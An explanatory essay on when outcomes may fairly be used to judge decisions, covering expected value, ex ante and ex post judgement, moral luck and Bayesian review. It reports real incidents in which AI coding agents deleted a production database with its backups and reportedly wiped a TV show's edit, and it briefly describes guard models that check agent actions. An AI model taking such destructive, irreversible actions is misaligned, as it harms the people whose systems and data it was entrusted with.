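# When Outcomes May Be Used to Judge an Agent's Actions

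## What a judge knows before and after an action

Anyone who judges an action can look at what the agent knew when it chose and at what happened afterwards. Courts in malpractice suits, regulators, voters and managers mostly judge after the fact, so they have both kinds of information. The two often support different verdicts, as when a careful surgeon loses a patient or a reckless driver gets home safely. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote a complaint in the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 that people censure someone who acted as wisely as the foreseeable circumstances allowed when chance spoils the result. Ignoring results altogether would be strange too. Investigators look into crashes and rarely into safe landings, and firms pay salespeople by what they sell. The question is when a result is legitimate evidence, and for what. Here, an agent is any person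 or program that acts, and a judge is any person, rule or model that evaluates the action.

### A folder that may have no backup

A software agent maintaining a company's server finds a large folder that looks unused. It can delete the folder or ask the owner first. A backup exists with probability 0.95, and the agent has no other evidence about this. If there is a backup, deleting the folder frees the space without losing data and is worth +10. If there is no backup, the company loses the data, and deleting is worth -400. Asking takes a little of the owner's time and is worth +8 either way.

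The expected value of an option is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability:

Delete: 0.95 × 10 - 0.05 × 400 = 9.5 - 20 = -10.5

Ask: 8

Deleting is worse than asking by 18.5 points on average, although it ends well 95 times in 100. Over a hundred such folders, an agent that always deletes can expect to gain 950 points and lose 2,000, while an agent that always asks gains 800. Deleting does worse because it beats asking by only 2 points when the backup exists and falls short by 408 when it doesn't. If p is the probability of a backup, the two options break even where 10p - 400(1 - p) = 8, which gives p = 408/410. The agent would have to be more than 99.5% sure of the backup for deleting to be the better choice.

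People are often surer of their backups than they should be. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code for software developers, was trying to repair a secondary database and mistakenly wiped a directory on the primary one, deleting about 300 GB before stopping the command. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that when staff looked for the daily backup, the storage bucket was empty. The backup job had been failing because it called the wrong version of its program, and the receiving mail server had rejected the emails reporting the error. Presumably anyone at the company would have said that morning that there was a backup. GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer had taken by hand six hours earlier for unrelated testing, but it lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

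### History, action, next observation, outcome

The history h is everything the agent had observed and done before choosing: its instructions, the folder's name and age, whatever it had read about the company's backup policy, and the commands it had already run. The action a is the delete command or the message to the owner. The next observation o' is what the environment returns immediately after the action, in this case a line reading "deleted". The outcome is the consequences that matter for the evaluation. Here, the outcome is whether the company still has the data when somebody needs it, which may not be known for months.

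Theorists usually model such situations as partially observable Markov decision processes. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly, but it receives observations that depend on that state, and its actions change the state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, notes that the agent therefore has to rely on its past actions and observations rather than on the state itself. Whether the backup exists is part of the hidden state, and 0.95 is the probability that it exists, given the agent's past actions and observations.

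*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) notes that in the standard model, the action is statistically independent of the hidden state given the history. A judge who has the agent's whole history therefore learns nothing about the backup from the agent's choice to delete. This independence fails when the agent knew something that is missing from the judge's copy of the history. For example, if the agent had listed the backup directory a minute earlier and the log did not keep that step, the agent's choice to delete is a sign that the backup was there.

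The line "deleted" appears whether or not a backup exists. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backup once the judge has read it is

(0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.95

which is where it stood before. The judge now knows that the command worked and is no wiser about whether it will cost anything. Another server might return something more telling. A line reading "deleted; no snapshot found" would push the probability of a backup close to zero. How much the next observation says about the outcome thus depends on the environment, and someone has to check it case by case.

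A recent case shows how much a judge's knowledge before an action can differ from what the judge knows afterward. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. The founder said that the same call deleted the volume-level backups, as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported. The call was a single request to a function named volumeDelete, which Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reproduces on the blog of Railway, which hosted the database. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data. Within days it had apparently restored all of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

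A judge who scored that deletion on the first day would have entered something like the -400, while one who waited a few days would have entered a 30-hour outage and a bad fright. Both would have said they were judging by the outcome. A judge has to stop following events at some point, and the choice of that point can change the verdict. Waiting does not always improve the verdict. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

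### Ex ante and ex post

An ex ante judgement uses only information available before the agent acted, while an ex post judgement also uses information that appeared afterwards. In the folder case, asking was better ex ante by 18.5 points, whether or not a backup existed. The ex post verdict depends on the backup. A judge who learns that it existed and compares the options' scores will find that deleting was better by 2 points. Judging each case separately, that judge will approve of 95 deletions in 100, and so approve of a habit that loses an average of 10.5 points per folder.

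Decision analysts have long favored the ex ante view when judging how good a decision was. Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, called a decision a bet, whose evaluation must depend on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016), a text for managers, raises more practical objections to judging by results: they may not be apparent until much later, and people see only the results of the option they chose. The folder example stipulates the value of asking, but in real life, once the folder is gone, nobody finds out what the owner would have answered.

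"Available before the agent acted" is less clear than it looks, because an agent can have information, or could have had it for the asking. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* draws the line generously: the evaluator should consider what the decision maker had "or failed to obtain", and how the decision maker processed it. Suppose the maintenance agent could look up whether the backup exists, at a cost of 1 point and with a reliable answer. It could then delete when the backup is there and ask when it isn't:

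0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 - 1 = 8.9

That is better than asking straight away. An ex ante judge can now fault the agent for deleting, and mildly fault it for asking, without knowing the outcome. The processing clause also matters for the GitLab engineer, who believed the command was running on the secondary server. As one of its repairs, GitLab planned to make the command prompt on all its machines show more clearly which one the user was on. If the machine's name was on the screen but easy to misread, a judge has to decide whether it counts as something the engineer knew.

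### Three sets of inputs

A judge may receive the history and the action, those two plus the next observation, or the whole sequence of events. These three options compare as follows for a deletion.

| Inputs | Earliest moment the judge has them | Probability of a backup, as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| (h, a) | before the command runs | 0.95 |
| (h, a, o') | a moment after it runs | 0.95 |
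| the whole sequence | when somebody needs the folder | 1 or 0 |

The middle row is already an ex post judgement because o' comes after the action, but the judge knows no more about the backup than before.

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares one model's scores under all three sets of inputs. The model, JEV, answers a question with a number between 0 and 1. It scored whether each of the 2,849 actions in 167 recorded runs had helped achieve the goal. The runs came from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands such as "take" and "heat". The researchers then ranked the actions within each run by score. Compared with the ranking under (h, a), adding the immediate feedback moved an action by 1.95 places on average, and showing the whole run moved it by 3.30 places.

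In one run, the task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the mug in cold, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. JEV scored the premature placement at 0.79 from the history and action alone, 0.90 with the immediate feedback (o') added, and 0.60 with the whole run in view. It scored opening the microwave, a necessary step, at 0.20, 0.18 and 0.76 under the same three conditions. For both actions, the immediate feedback moved the score away from its final value. This is a single run, chosen as an illustration, and a change in ranking does not by itself show that the later ranking is more accurate. But it does show that a judge's score with o' need not fall between its score from the history and action alone and its score from the whole run.

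### What the judgement is for

People judge actions to decide whether to allow them, to grade the decisions behind them, to blame, to reward and to teach. These five purposes do not obviously require the same information.

Allowing is the simplest case because timing largely determines what the judge can know. Someone who must decide whether the delete command may run has h and a, but the next observation and the outcome do not exist yet. Designers of gates for AI agents, which are checks that allow, block or return an action before it runs, work within this limit. The guard model in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) can audit a completed run, but for a check before execution it receives the user's request, the available tools, the history and the proposed action. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026) likewise uses the instruction, the current screen state and the proposed action.

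A judge grading an action can look at its outcome, and the dispute is over whether the outcome should count. Baron and Hershey hold that information that became available only after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality, and much of the psychology since has dealt with outcome bias, people's tendency to count the outcome anyway. Amstat News (2026) classifies cases by whether the decision was good or bad and whether the result was. It classifies the lucky deletion as "dumb luck", which it calls dangerous because it teaches people to repeat bad decisions. The opposite case, a sound decision with a bad result, would occur if the agent asked the owner and the owner mistakenly answered "go ahead". All this assumes that the judge knows what the agent knew. Baron and Hershey allow that a judge with only half the log may treat the result as a clue to the missing half.

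Baron and Hershey are more willing to let outcomes count when assigning blame. They think it generally makes sense to punish more severely when the consequences are more severe, partly because it is hard to find out what someone knew and the damage is a clue to the degree of negligence, and partly because a simple rule may set a clearer precedent. The drawback is that if two agents with identical histories each delete a folder, and only one folder has a backup, only the agent that deleted the other folder is blamed. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether that is unfair or simply how responsibility works.

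Someone who pays for results may never see the history. If the owner pays a contractor 10 for every folder that disappears harmlessly and charges 400 for every loss, a contractor who always deletes loses 10.5 per folder on average and has good reason to start asking first. If the contractor has been paid and has left before anyone misses the data, always deleting earns 10 per folder. Results can give the right incentive here if they arrive in time and the contractor pays in full for the bad ones.

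Outcomes may be used to teach an agent, though not to grade it, because the lesson concerns its next decision. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with cards. Someone who draws a red card from a deck of unknown composition learns a little about the deck, while someone who draws one from an ordinary deck and puts it back learns nothing. Suppose the agent's 0.95 came from 20 earlier folders, 19 of which had backups. A missing backup makes that 19 in 21, or about 0.90, and the agent should use the lower figure for the next folder, where deleting now has an expected value of about -29. If the 0.95 was a well-established rate across thousands of folders, one more loss should hardly change it. In both cases, deleting was already the worse choice the first time, and the loss does not change that.

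## Whether an action is right because of what actually follows

If a backup exists, the agent that deletes the folder does 2 points better than it would have by asking. Some moral philosophers would conclude that deleting was right, however reckless it was. G. E. Moore argued in *Ethics* (1912) that what people ought to do depends on how good the results of each available act would in fact be, whether or not anyone could have known. Moore was a consequentialist, meaning he thought that consequences alone make acts right or wrong. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman uses the name "Objective View" for the general position that people ought to do what is in fact best. He extends it to other moral theories, since "best" can also mean best by some rule or best as a display of virtue. Graham (2021), in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, tentatively defends a position of this kind,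 in which facts other than the agent's beliefs and evidence determine whether an act was wrong.

Frank Jackson argued in 1991 that consequentialists should judge actions by their expected value rather than their actual outcomes. Zimmerman defends a broader version of that idea, the Prospective View, on which an agent ought to choose whatever is morally most reasonable given her evidence. On the Subjective View, what she ought to choose depends on her beliefs, however badly they fit the evidence.

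### Jill's three drugs

Jackson's example, which Zimmerman varies in several ways, concerns a physician, Jill, and her patient John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. In a version described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Living with Uncertainty*, drug A would in fact be best for John, but Jill believes that drug B would be. If John's test results favor drug C, Jill ought to give A according to the Objective View, B according to the Subjective View and C according to the Prospective View.

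The harder version is the one in which Jill's beliefs match her evidence. She knows that B is a partial cure and that without treatment the condition will become permanent. She also knows that one of A and C is a complete cure and the other is poison, but she has no idea which is which. (In fact A is the cure.) Put a complete cure at 50, a partial cure at 40, a permanent complaint at 0 and death at -1,000. The expected values are then

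Drug A or drug C: 0.5 × 50 - 0.5 × 1,000 = -475

Drug B: 40

No treatment: 0

Almost everyone agrees that Jill should give B, even though she knows that whichever drug is the complete cure would do 10 points better. This goes beyond ordinary uncertainty about which act is best, because Jill can rightly choose B while being certain that it is not the best option.

Smith, in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, explains how Zimmerman uses this to argue against the Objective View. A conscientious person does not deliberately do what she believes to be wrong, yet a conscientious doctor in Jill's position gives B. On the Objective View, Jill knows that giving B is wrong, so Zimmerman concludes that the view must be mistaken. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* calls the argument powerful but not decisive, and Bykvist (2018), in *Some critical comments on Zimmerman's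 ignorance and moral obligation*, would give up a constraint the argument relies on.

Objectivists can also reply, as Peter Graham did in 2010, that conscientious people sometimes knowingly do a small wrong to avoid risking a terrible one. With the numbers above, giving B is certain to fall 10 points short of the best available result. Giving A or C falls short by either 0 or 1,050 points, or 525 on average. A doctor who wants to keep her expected wrongdoing low will therefore give B.

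If the size of the shortfall measures how serious a wrong is, a doctor following Graham will always choose the same option as one following Zimmerman. An option's expected shortfall is the expected value of the best result available minus the option's own expected value. The first term is the same for every option (50 in Jill's case), so the option with the smallest expected shortfall has the highest expected value. Zimmerman has argued that Graham's position differs from his own only in terminology. That seems right about guidance for Jill, since a doctor following either position would give B. But the positions still differ in how they judge what she did, because only the objectivist has to add that she acted wrongly.

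### Ten miners and an adviser

The miners case has the same structure, and philosophers use it more often. Donald Regan published a version in 1980, and Derek Parfit later adapted it. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) gives this version. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, and blocking the other drowns all ten. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides and only the lowest miner drowns.

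| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers should block neither, although they know that a miner will die whom another choice would save. Blocking A becomes the better choice only when the probability that the miners are in A exceeds 0.9.

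Moore answered the complaint that nobody can act on unknown facts by saying that we may be justified in claiming we ought to do something if it is probably the best act. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this doesn't help the rescuers, since blocking neither has zero probability of being best. They doubt the answer in other cases too. A driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road can be nearly sure that no car is coming, and so that speeding through would in fact be best, but she still ought to slow down. If the hazard were a mud puddle, she could reasonably drive on, even though the probabilities and the ranking of results would be the same. Her decision should depend on how much worse the bad result is, which a ranking of acts from best to worst leaves out.

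So far the miners case supports the view that what an agent ought to do depends on her evidence, but advice is harder for that view to explain. Suppose the agent concludes that she ought to leave both shafts open, and an adviser who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If the agent was talking about what is best given her evidence, she was right, and the adviser has no grounds for saying "no". Yet the adviser seems to be correcting her answer to the same question. Judith Thomson observed that when somebody asks her for moral advice, she thinks it is her job to find out the facts, and not just what the person believes.

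A defender of the evidence view might say that the advice becomes true as the agent hears it, because she then has new evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that the adviser and the agent would then be talking about different moments, and so would not be disagreeing. The defense also works only if the agent trusts the adviser. If she takes him for a liar, her evidence does not change in favor of blocking A, and he would be saying something they both know to be false. The adviser also believes, and does not merely say, that she ought to block A.

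Pruss (2011) questions whether this is advice at all. He argues that if the agent does not already believe that the miners are in shaft A, the adviser is recommending something she can't do, as when someone tells a thief who has gambled the money away to pay it back at once. That argument seems hasty when the adviser can tell her where the miners are. But an adviser must consider what the listener will do with the advice. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) gives the example of "block a shaft", which no well-meaning, all-knowing adviser would say to someone who would then block the wrong one.

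Still, the argument from advice supports less than Moore needed. It gives good reason to think that an agent deciding what to do wants more than a summary of her present evidence. But the adviser speaks before she acts. Someone who locates the miners an hour later can also say that she ought to have blocked A, but can no longer help her decide.

### Two senses of "ought"

Many philosophers would say that the agent and the adviser are using "ought" in different senses. In the objective sense, people ought to do what is best in light of all the facts, and in the subjective sense, what is best in light of their information. On this view, the rescuers subjectively ought to block neither shaft and objectively ought to block the one the miners are in, and these two claims don't contradict each other. Both senses are useful. The objective sense describes what an ideal observer would hope the agent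 does, and failing to do what she subjectively ought to do is a sign that something has gone wrong in her thinking.

Kolodny and MacFarlane object that, on this view, the adviser doesn't contradict the agent, because his claim is about all the facts and hers is about her evidence. They also describe a case that neither sense fits. In this case, the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands better than the agent how the water will flow. He knows that if the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and seal off shaft A, sending all the water into B. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide between the shafts. If they block B, all the water will go into A.

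On the adviser's information, blocking A saves nine miners wherever they are, while blocking B or blocking neither saves all ten or none. So he tells the agent that she ought to block A. But on her own evidence, she ought to block neither. In light of all the facts, it would be best to block neither if the miners are in A and to block B if they are in B, since that would save all ten. The adviser's "ought" therefore needs a third sense, and advisers with different partial knowledge would need more. Jackson called this an "annoying profusion of oughts".

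Perhaps "ought" has one meaning and the context determines which body of evidence is relevant. If that is always the speaker's evidence, two people cannot disagree about what to do, just as a caller in Miami who says "it's warm here" doesn't disagree with one in Anchorage who says it isn't. They can disagree if the relevant evidence is instead the pooled evidence of everyone who might offer advice, but the pool then has to include even the most unlikely advisers, such as Kolodny and MacFarlane's imagined physicists, who hear voices while running a neutrino experiment in a neighboring shaft. The agent has no idea what such people know, so she could no longer be confident that she ought to block neither shaft.

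Kolodny and MacFarlane's own, more radical solution is to give up modus ponens, the rule that allows someone to infer q from "if p, then q" and p. It seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B, which contradicts the verdict that they ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane keep both conditionals and the verdict. Roughly, each conditional concerns what the rescuers ought to do given information that includes the miners' location, so it doesn't support the conclusion when nobody knows that location. They argue that most everyday uses of the rule are still legitimate. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso, 2026) also addresses how "ought" depends on information and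 the apparent failure of modus ponens.

Someone judging an action can avoid having to settle the logic of "ought" by saying which information the verdict assumes. "Best given what Jill knew", "best given what the pharmacist could have told her" and "best given all the facts" are compatible, and none needs a special sense of "ought". The last, however, assumes that somebody could in principle compare all the consequences.

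### Consequences nobody observes

James Lenman argued in 2000 that this comparison is hopeless because we can never know most of an act's consequences. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives the example of a doctor who, centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016) why small acts have such effects too. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child and its descendants do is a consequence of stopping at the road.

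Moore hoped in 1903 that the effects of an act fade with time, so that the early ones usually determine which act is better. Greaves thinks this implausible, since the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. We also cannot expect the later effects to cancel out. Suppose helping the old lady is worth 1 point, and 10,000 unforeseeable effects follow, each of which independently adds or subtracts 1 point with equal probability. The standard deviation of their sum is the square root of 10,000, or 100 points, which is far larger than the 1 foreseeable point. The probability that helping was better overall is therefore about 50.4%. Greaves concludes that nobody can ever justifiably be much more than 50% confident that one act has better total consequences than another.

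Greaves then argues that this hardly matters to the choice, because the expected advantage of helping is still 1 point. Helping might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but for every such possibility there is an equally plausible one in which walking on leads to his birth. The two possibilities contribute equal and opposite amounts to the expected difference between the acts, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out. Feldman argues that using expected value does not make utilitarianism any more practical. Greaves answers that he assumes the agent must estimate the total expected value of each act, when only the difference between them matters.

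Lenman had anticipated the appeal to expected value and objected that it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give possibilities equal probability when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, that rule leads to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single color, you have no reason to favor red over not-red, so red gets a probability of 1/2. But you also have no reason to favor any one of n colors, so red gets 1/n. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted rule is false but thinks some restricted form of it must be true, because doctors and statisticians use it whenever they start from a flat prior and update it on the results of a medical trial. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) expresses less confidence that anyone can defend the rule independently, but argues that practical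 rationality would collapse without it.

Greaves's reply does not cover cases where people have real but conflicting reasons to expect large side effects. Charity evaluators rank the Against Malaria Foundation highly because its bednets prevent the deaths of young children. Their standard calculation leaves out the effect on population size, which could be larger than the benefit to the children and might be good or bad. There are serious arguments on both sides, and they are not symmetrical, so they don't cancel out. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and does not claim to have solved it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse.

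Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that the options an agent did not take have no consequences, so an objectivist must compare what happened with what would have happened, and there may be no fact about the latter. Suppose you helped an old lady instead of going to the pub, and somebody would have tossed a coin if you had gone there. Hájek denies that there is any truth about how the coin would have landed. He says the same about which child someone would have conceived that night. On his view, there may also be no fact about what the folder's owner would have answered.

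Hájek also imagines a psychopath who considers arming a doomsday device that goes off if a fair coin lands heads. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he armed it, since they might not. Arming it is so wrong because there is a 1/2 chance that they would, and the comparison leaves this out. Hájek considers whether objective consequentialists could rescue their view by appealing to short-term consequences or to probabilities.

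A person who reports that something "turned out well" has seen only a short stretch of events following one of the options. Those events can still improve an estimate, as when someone learns that the backup existed and can better judge the total value of the deletion. But this estimate is still an expected value, calculated later with more information, and not the actual total that Moore's view requires.

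### Wrong without blame

Whether Jill did the right thing is a separate question from whether anyone should blame her. An objectivist will say that giving B was wrong but that she deserves no blame for it. If a colleague tosses a coin, gives A and cures the patient completely, he did the right thing on the Objective View, though almost anyone would blame him. Objectivists need to separate the two questions because otherwise they would have to blame Jill and praise the colleague.

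Zimmerman also separates the two questions. In *Living with Uncertainty*, he holds that what people ought to do depends on their evidence, and he treats responsibility for what has already happened separately. So someone who thinks an act's results have no bearing on whether it is right can still ask whether they affect how much blame the agent deserves.

Philosophers discuss that question under the name of moral luck, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made famous. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), introduce it with two drunk drivers. Sally and John have had the same amount to drink, and both drive home. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies. Nobody stumbles in front of John's. Three claims about them seem plausible but cannot all be true:

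1. People are morally responsible only for what is under their control.
2. Sally and John differ only in something that neither of them controlled.
3. Sally is more blameworthy than John.

Someone who accepts moral luck gives up the claim that people can be blamed only for what they control. Nagel pointed out that this claim would rule out much of our moral judgment if people applied it consistently, since nobody controls their temperament or the situations they face. The drawback of giving it up is that how much blame a driver deserves then depends partly on where a child on the pavement steps.

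Those who deny moral luck hold that Sally and John are equally blameworthy. They can still say that Sally is responsible for more than John is, a death as well as driving drunk, even though she is no worse a person or driver. They have to explain why so many people would be angrier with her.

One explanation is that people treat the death as evidence of carelessness. In real cases we aren't told that two drivers were equally careless, and a driver who hits a child may well have been going faster or paying less attention. Nobes (2023) defends a similar psychological account, in which people's judgements of culpability, especially for unintended harm, depend heavily on how negligent they think the agent was. This explanation preserves the claim about control and makes the anger understandable, but it gives no reason to blame Sally more once we really accept that she and John drove alike.

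### What people say when they see both cases

Kneer and Machery recruited Americans online to test whether people blame the unlucky agent more. In one pair of stories, a mother leaves her two-year-old son standing beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. Anna returns to find her son drowned, while Beth finds hers where she left him. In another pair, a toymaker buys paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead and doesn't test it. The paint is safe in one story, and three children die in the other. Participants rated how wrong and how permissible the act was, and how much blame and punishment the agent deserved, on scales from 1 to 7.

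Some participants read only one story of a pair, and others read both. The table gives the effect of the outcome for those who read one story, as Cohen's d (the difference between the average ratings divided by the ratings' standard deviation). Among those who read both, it gives the share who rated the two agents identically.

| Judgement | Effect, bath (196 people) | Effect, toymaker (254) | Rated identically, bath (95) | Rated identically, toymaker (320) |
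|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.36 | 89% | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.33 | 87% | 83% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% | 90% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 1.07 | 64% | 55% |

People who saw only one story judged the unlucky agent more harshly, although the effect on permissibility was not statistically significant. When people saw both stories, more than four in five gave the two agents the same ratings for wrongness, blame and permissibility. In a further study, 87% of 89 people agreed that Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth. Another 121 people read no story and were asked about two people who do exactly the same thing with different results. About three quarters said the two were equally blameworthy.

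Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle hardly arises, because very few people share the intuition behind it. That conclusion is a little strong, since a majority can't settle whether Sally is more blameworthy than John, and reading the two stories together may prompt people to be consistent. The unlucky story also always came first in the side-by-side ratings, but one variant used a single toymaker story with two imagined endings and found much the same pattern. Philosophers can no longer assume that everyone, on reflection, blames Sally more, at least among Westerners, who make up most of the participants in this research. Wording may also matter. The psychologist Fiery Cushman suggested to Kneer and Machery that outcomes influence answers about "blame" more than answers about who is "blameworthy".

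Punishment is the exception, since only 52% of the 89 people agreed that Anna and Beth deserved the same punishment. Kneer and Machery don't find this puzzling, because punishment can also serve purposes such as deterrence. David Lewis compared the lighter punishment of failed attempts to a lottery.

The researchers also investigated why people who see only one story judge the unlucky agent more harshly. In a study with 566 participants, readers of the two bath stories gave similar answers about what the mother knew and believed, but differed on what she should have believed. Average agreement that she should have thought an accident highly probable was 5.72 for Anna and 5.18 for Beth. When asked how probable an accident had been, readers answered 59% on average for Anna and 47% for Beth. Statistically, this difference in estimated probability accounted for most or all of the difference in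 perceived negligence.

Kneer and Machery attribute the gap to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was once it is known. They acknowledge that it may be reasonable to think an accident was more probable after learning that one happened. Even then, they argue, Anna is no more negligent than Beth, because negligence depends on how probable the accident was when she left the room.

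## What an outcome reveals about the decision behind it

A judge usually has to guess how probable an accident was when the mother left the room. Similarly, a hospital committee reviewing an operation may not know what the surgeon had read about the patient, how carefully she weighed it, or whether a colleague had warned her. The result of the operation can help the committee guess. How much it helps depends on how much more often poor decisions end badly than sound ones do, and on what the committee already knows.

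### A death after an operation

Call a decision to operate sound if a competent colleague could defend it on the information the surgeon had. From earlier reviews, the committee expects 70% of this surgeon's decisions to be sound. Patients die after 8% of the sound decisions and 20% of the poor ones. About today's case, the committee knows only that she operated and the patient died. Out of 1,000 decisions, 700 would be sound and 56 of those would end in death, while 300 would be poor and 60 of those would end in death. The probability that today's decision was sound is therefore

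0.056 / (0.056 + 0.060) = 0.056 / 0.116 ≈ 0.48

The committee was fairly confident in the surgeon and now can't tell whether the decision was sound. If the patient had survived, the probability that it was sound would have been 0.644/0.884, or about 0.73, which is barely above where it started, because most patients survive poor decisions too. A death multiplies the odds that the decision was sound by 0.08/0.20 = 0.4, while a survival multiplies them by 0.92/0.80 = 1.15. This difference gives investigators a good reason to spend their time on crashes rather than safe landings. But a death is far from proof of a poor decision, since a committee that condemned the surgeon after every death would be wrong 56 times in 116.

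### What the committee already knows

Now suppose the committee has the surgeon's complete file and can follow everything in it. The operation would relieve the patient's pain and probably give him five more years, and his risk of dying from it, on all the information anyone had, was 8%. The members are still only 70% sure that operating was sound, because they disagree about whether five years and less pain are worth that risk. The patient's death doesn't help them settle this. His risk was 8% whichever side is right, so the calculation becomes

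(0.7 × 0.08) / (0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.08) = 0.7

Once the committee members know what the surgeon knew, the death gives them no further information about whether the decision was sound. Their knowledge "screens off" the outcome. The 20% death rate after poor decisions was an average, and it was high because some of those decisions were poor because they ignored signs of danger. The file shows there were no such signs here, so the average no longer applies to this patient.

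In general, an outcome is evidence about a decision only if, given everything else the judge knows, it is more or less likely after a sound decision than after a poor one. Baron and Hershey make a similar point by distinguishing what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. An outcome can legitimately change a judge's view of a decision by changing the judge's beliefs about what only the decision maker knew.

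An outcome most often reveals something about a decision when the people judging it lack information the decision-maker had. Suppose a test had told the surgeon whether her patient's risk was 4% or 12%, and the committee hasn't seen the result and thinks the two equally likely. After a death, the probability that the result was 12% is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.04), or 0.75. If operating was reasonable at 4% and rash at 12%, the committee should think worse of her. Baron and Hershey discuss an older study in which nurses judged a colleague who had left a bed railing down. The nurses gave a higher probability of harm when the patient had fallen out of bed. That may have been a mistake, or they may have reasonably inferred that the patient had been confused or sleeping badly, which the colleague could have seen.

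A committee can also be unsure how the surgeon reasoned. It may have the same scan she had but be unable to read it. If she wrote "no sign of heart failure" and the patient then died of heart failure, the members have some reason to suspect that she missed a sign. But uncertainty about her reasoning isn't enough to make the death informative. A surgeon who weighed the risks carefully and one who tossed a coin will lose the same share of patients if both operate on the same people with the same skill. So if the committee knows the true risk and what she did, the death can't help it tell whether she weighed the risks or tossed a coin.

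The last possibility is that the committee doubts the stated probabilities. The surgeon's file lists a risk of 8%, but perhaps she took that figure from an outdated table when a better one on her desk gave a higher risk. A death makes the higher figure more credible and therefore counts against her. It would not count against her if nobody could have known better. Suppose she and the committee had both read two equally good studies, one giving a risk of 4% and the other 12%. A death raises the probability that the 12% figure is right to 0.75, but the surgeon couldn't have known which study was right. The committee should use the updated probabilities for the next patient without changing its view of her decision.

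Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew. For example, a surgeon can write a reassuring note in the file after an operation, but she can't change whether the patient died.

### A hundred operations

Suppose the committee doesn't know whether a surgeon habitually makes sound decisions or habitually makes poor ones, and it starts with a probability of 0.7 that she makes sound ones. After 100 operations on similar patients, d of whom died, the odds that her decisions are sound are

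(0.7 / 0.3) × 0.4^d × 1.15^(100 - d)

With 8 deaths, the probability that she decides soundly rises to 0.998, and with 20 deaths it falls to 0.002. One patient's death, considered alone, could only lower it to 0.48. Luck matters much less over a long series, because a surgeon who decides soundly will usually lose between 5 and 11 patients in 100, and one who decides poorly will usually lose between 16 and 24. The results leave much doubt only between those ranges. The probability is 0.75 with 13 deaths and 0.51 with 14.

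The calculation assumes that the surgeon decides the same way each time and that her patients are alike. If she takes the cases her colleagues refuse, she may decide better than any of them and still lose 20 patients in 100. Even a reliable judgment of her habits is only indirect evidence about a particular operation. If 70% of her decisions are sound and the rest are unrelated lapses, the committee cannot tell from the other 99 outcomes whether this decision was one of the lapses.

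### Is it a mistake to judge by outcomes?

If outcomes can be evidence about a decision, an experiment in which people rate a decision lower after a bad result does not by itself show that they are making a mistake. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, argued on these grounds that other researchers' studies had failed to establish a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism relies on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, which is inferring p from "if p, then q" and q. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether doing so is a bias.

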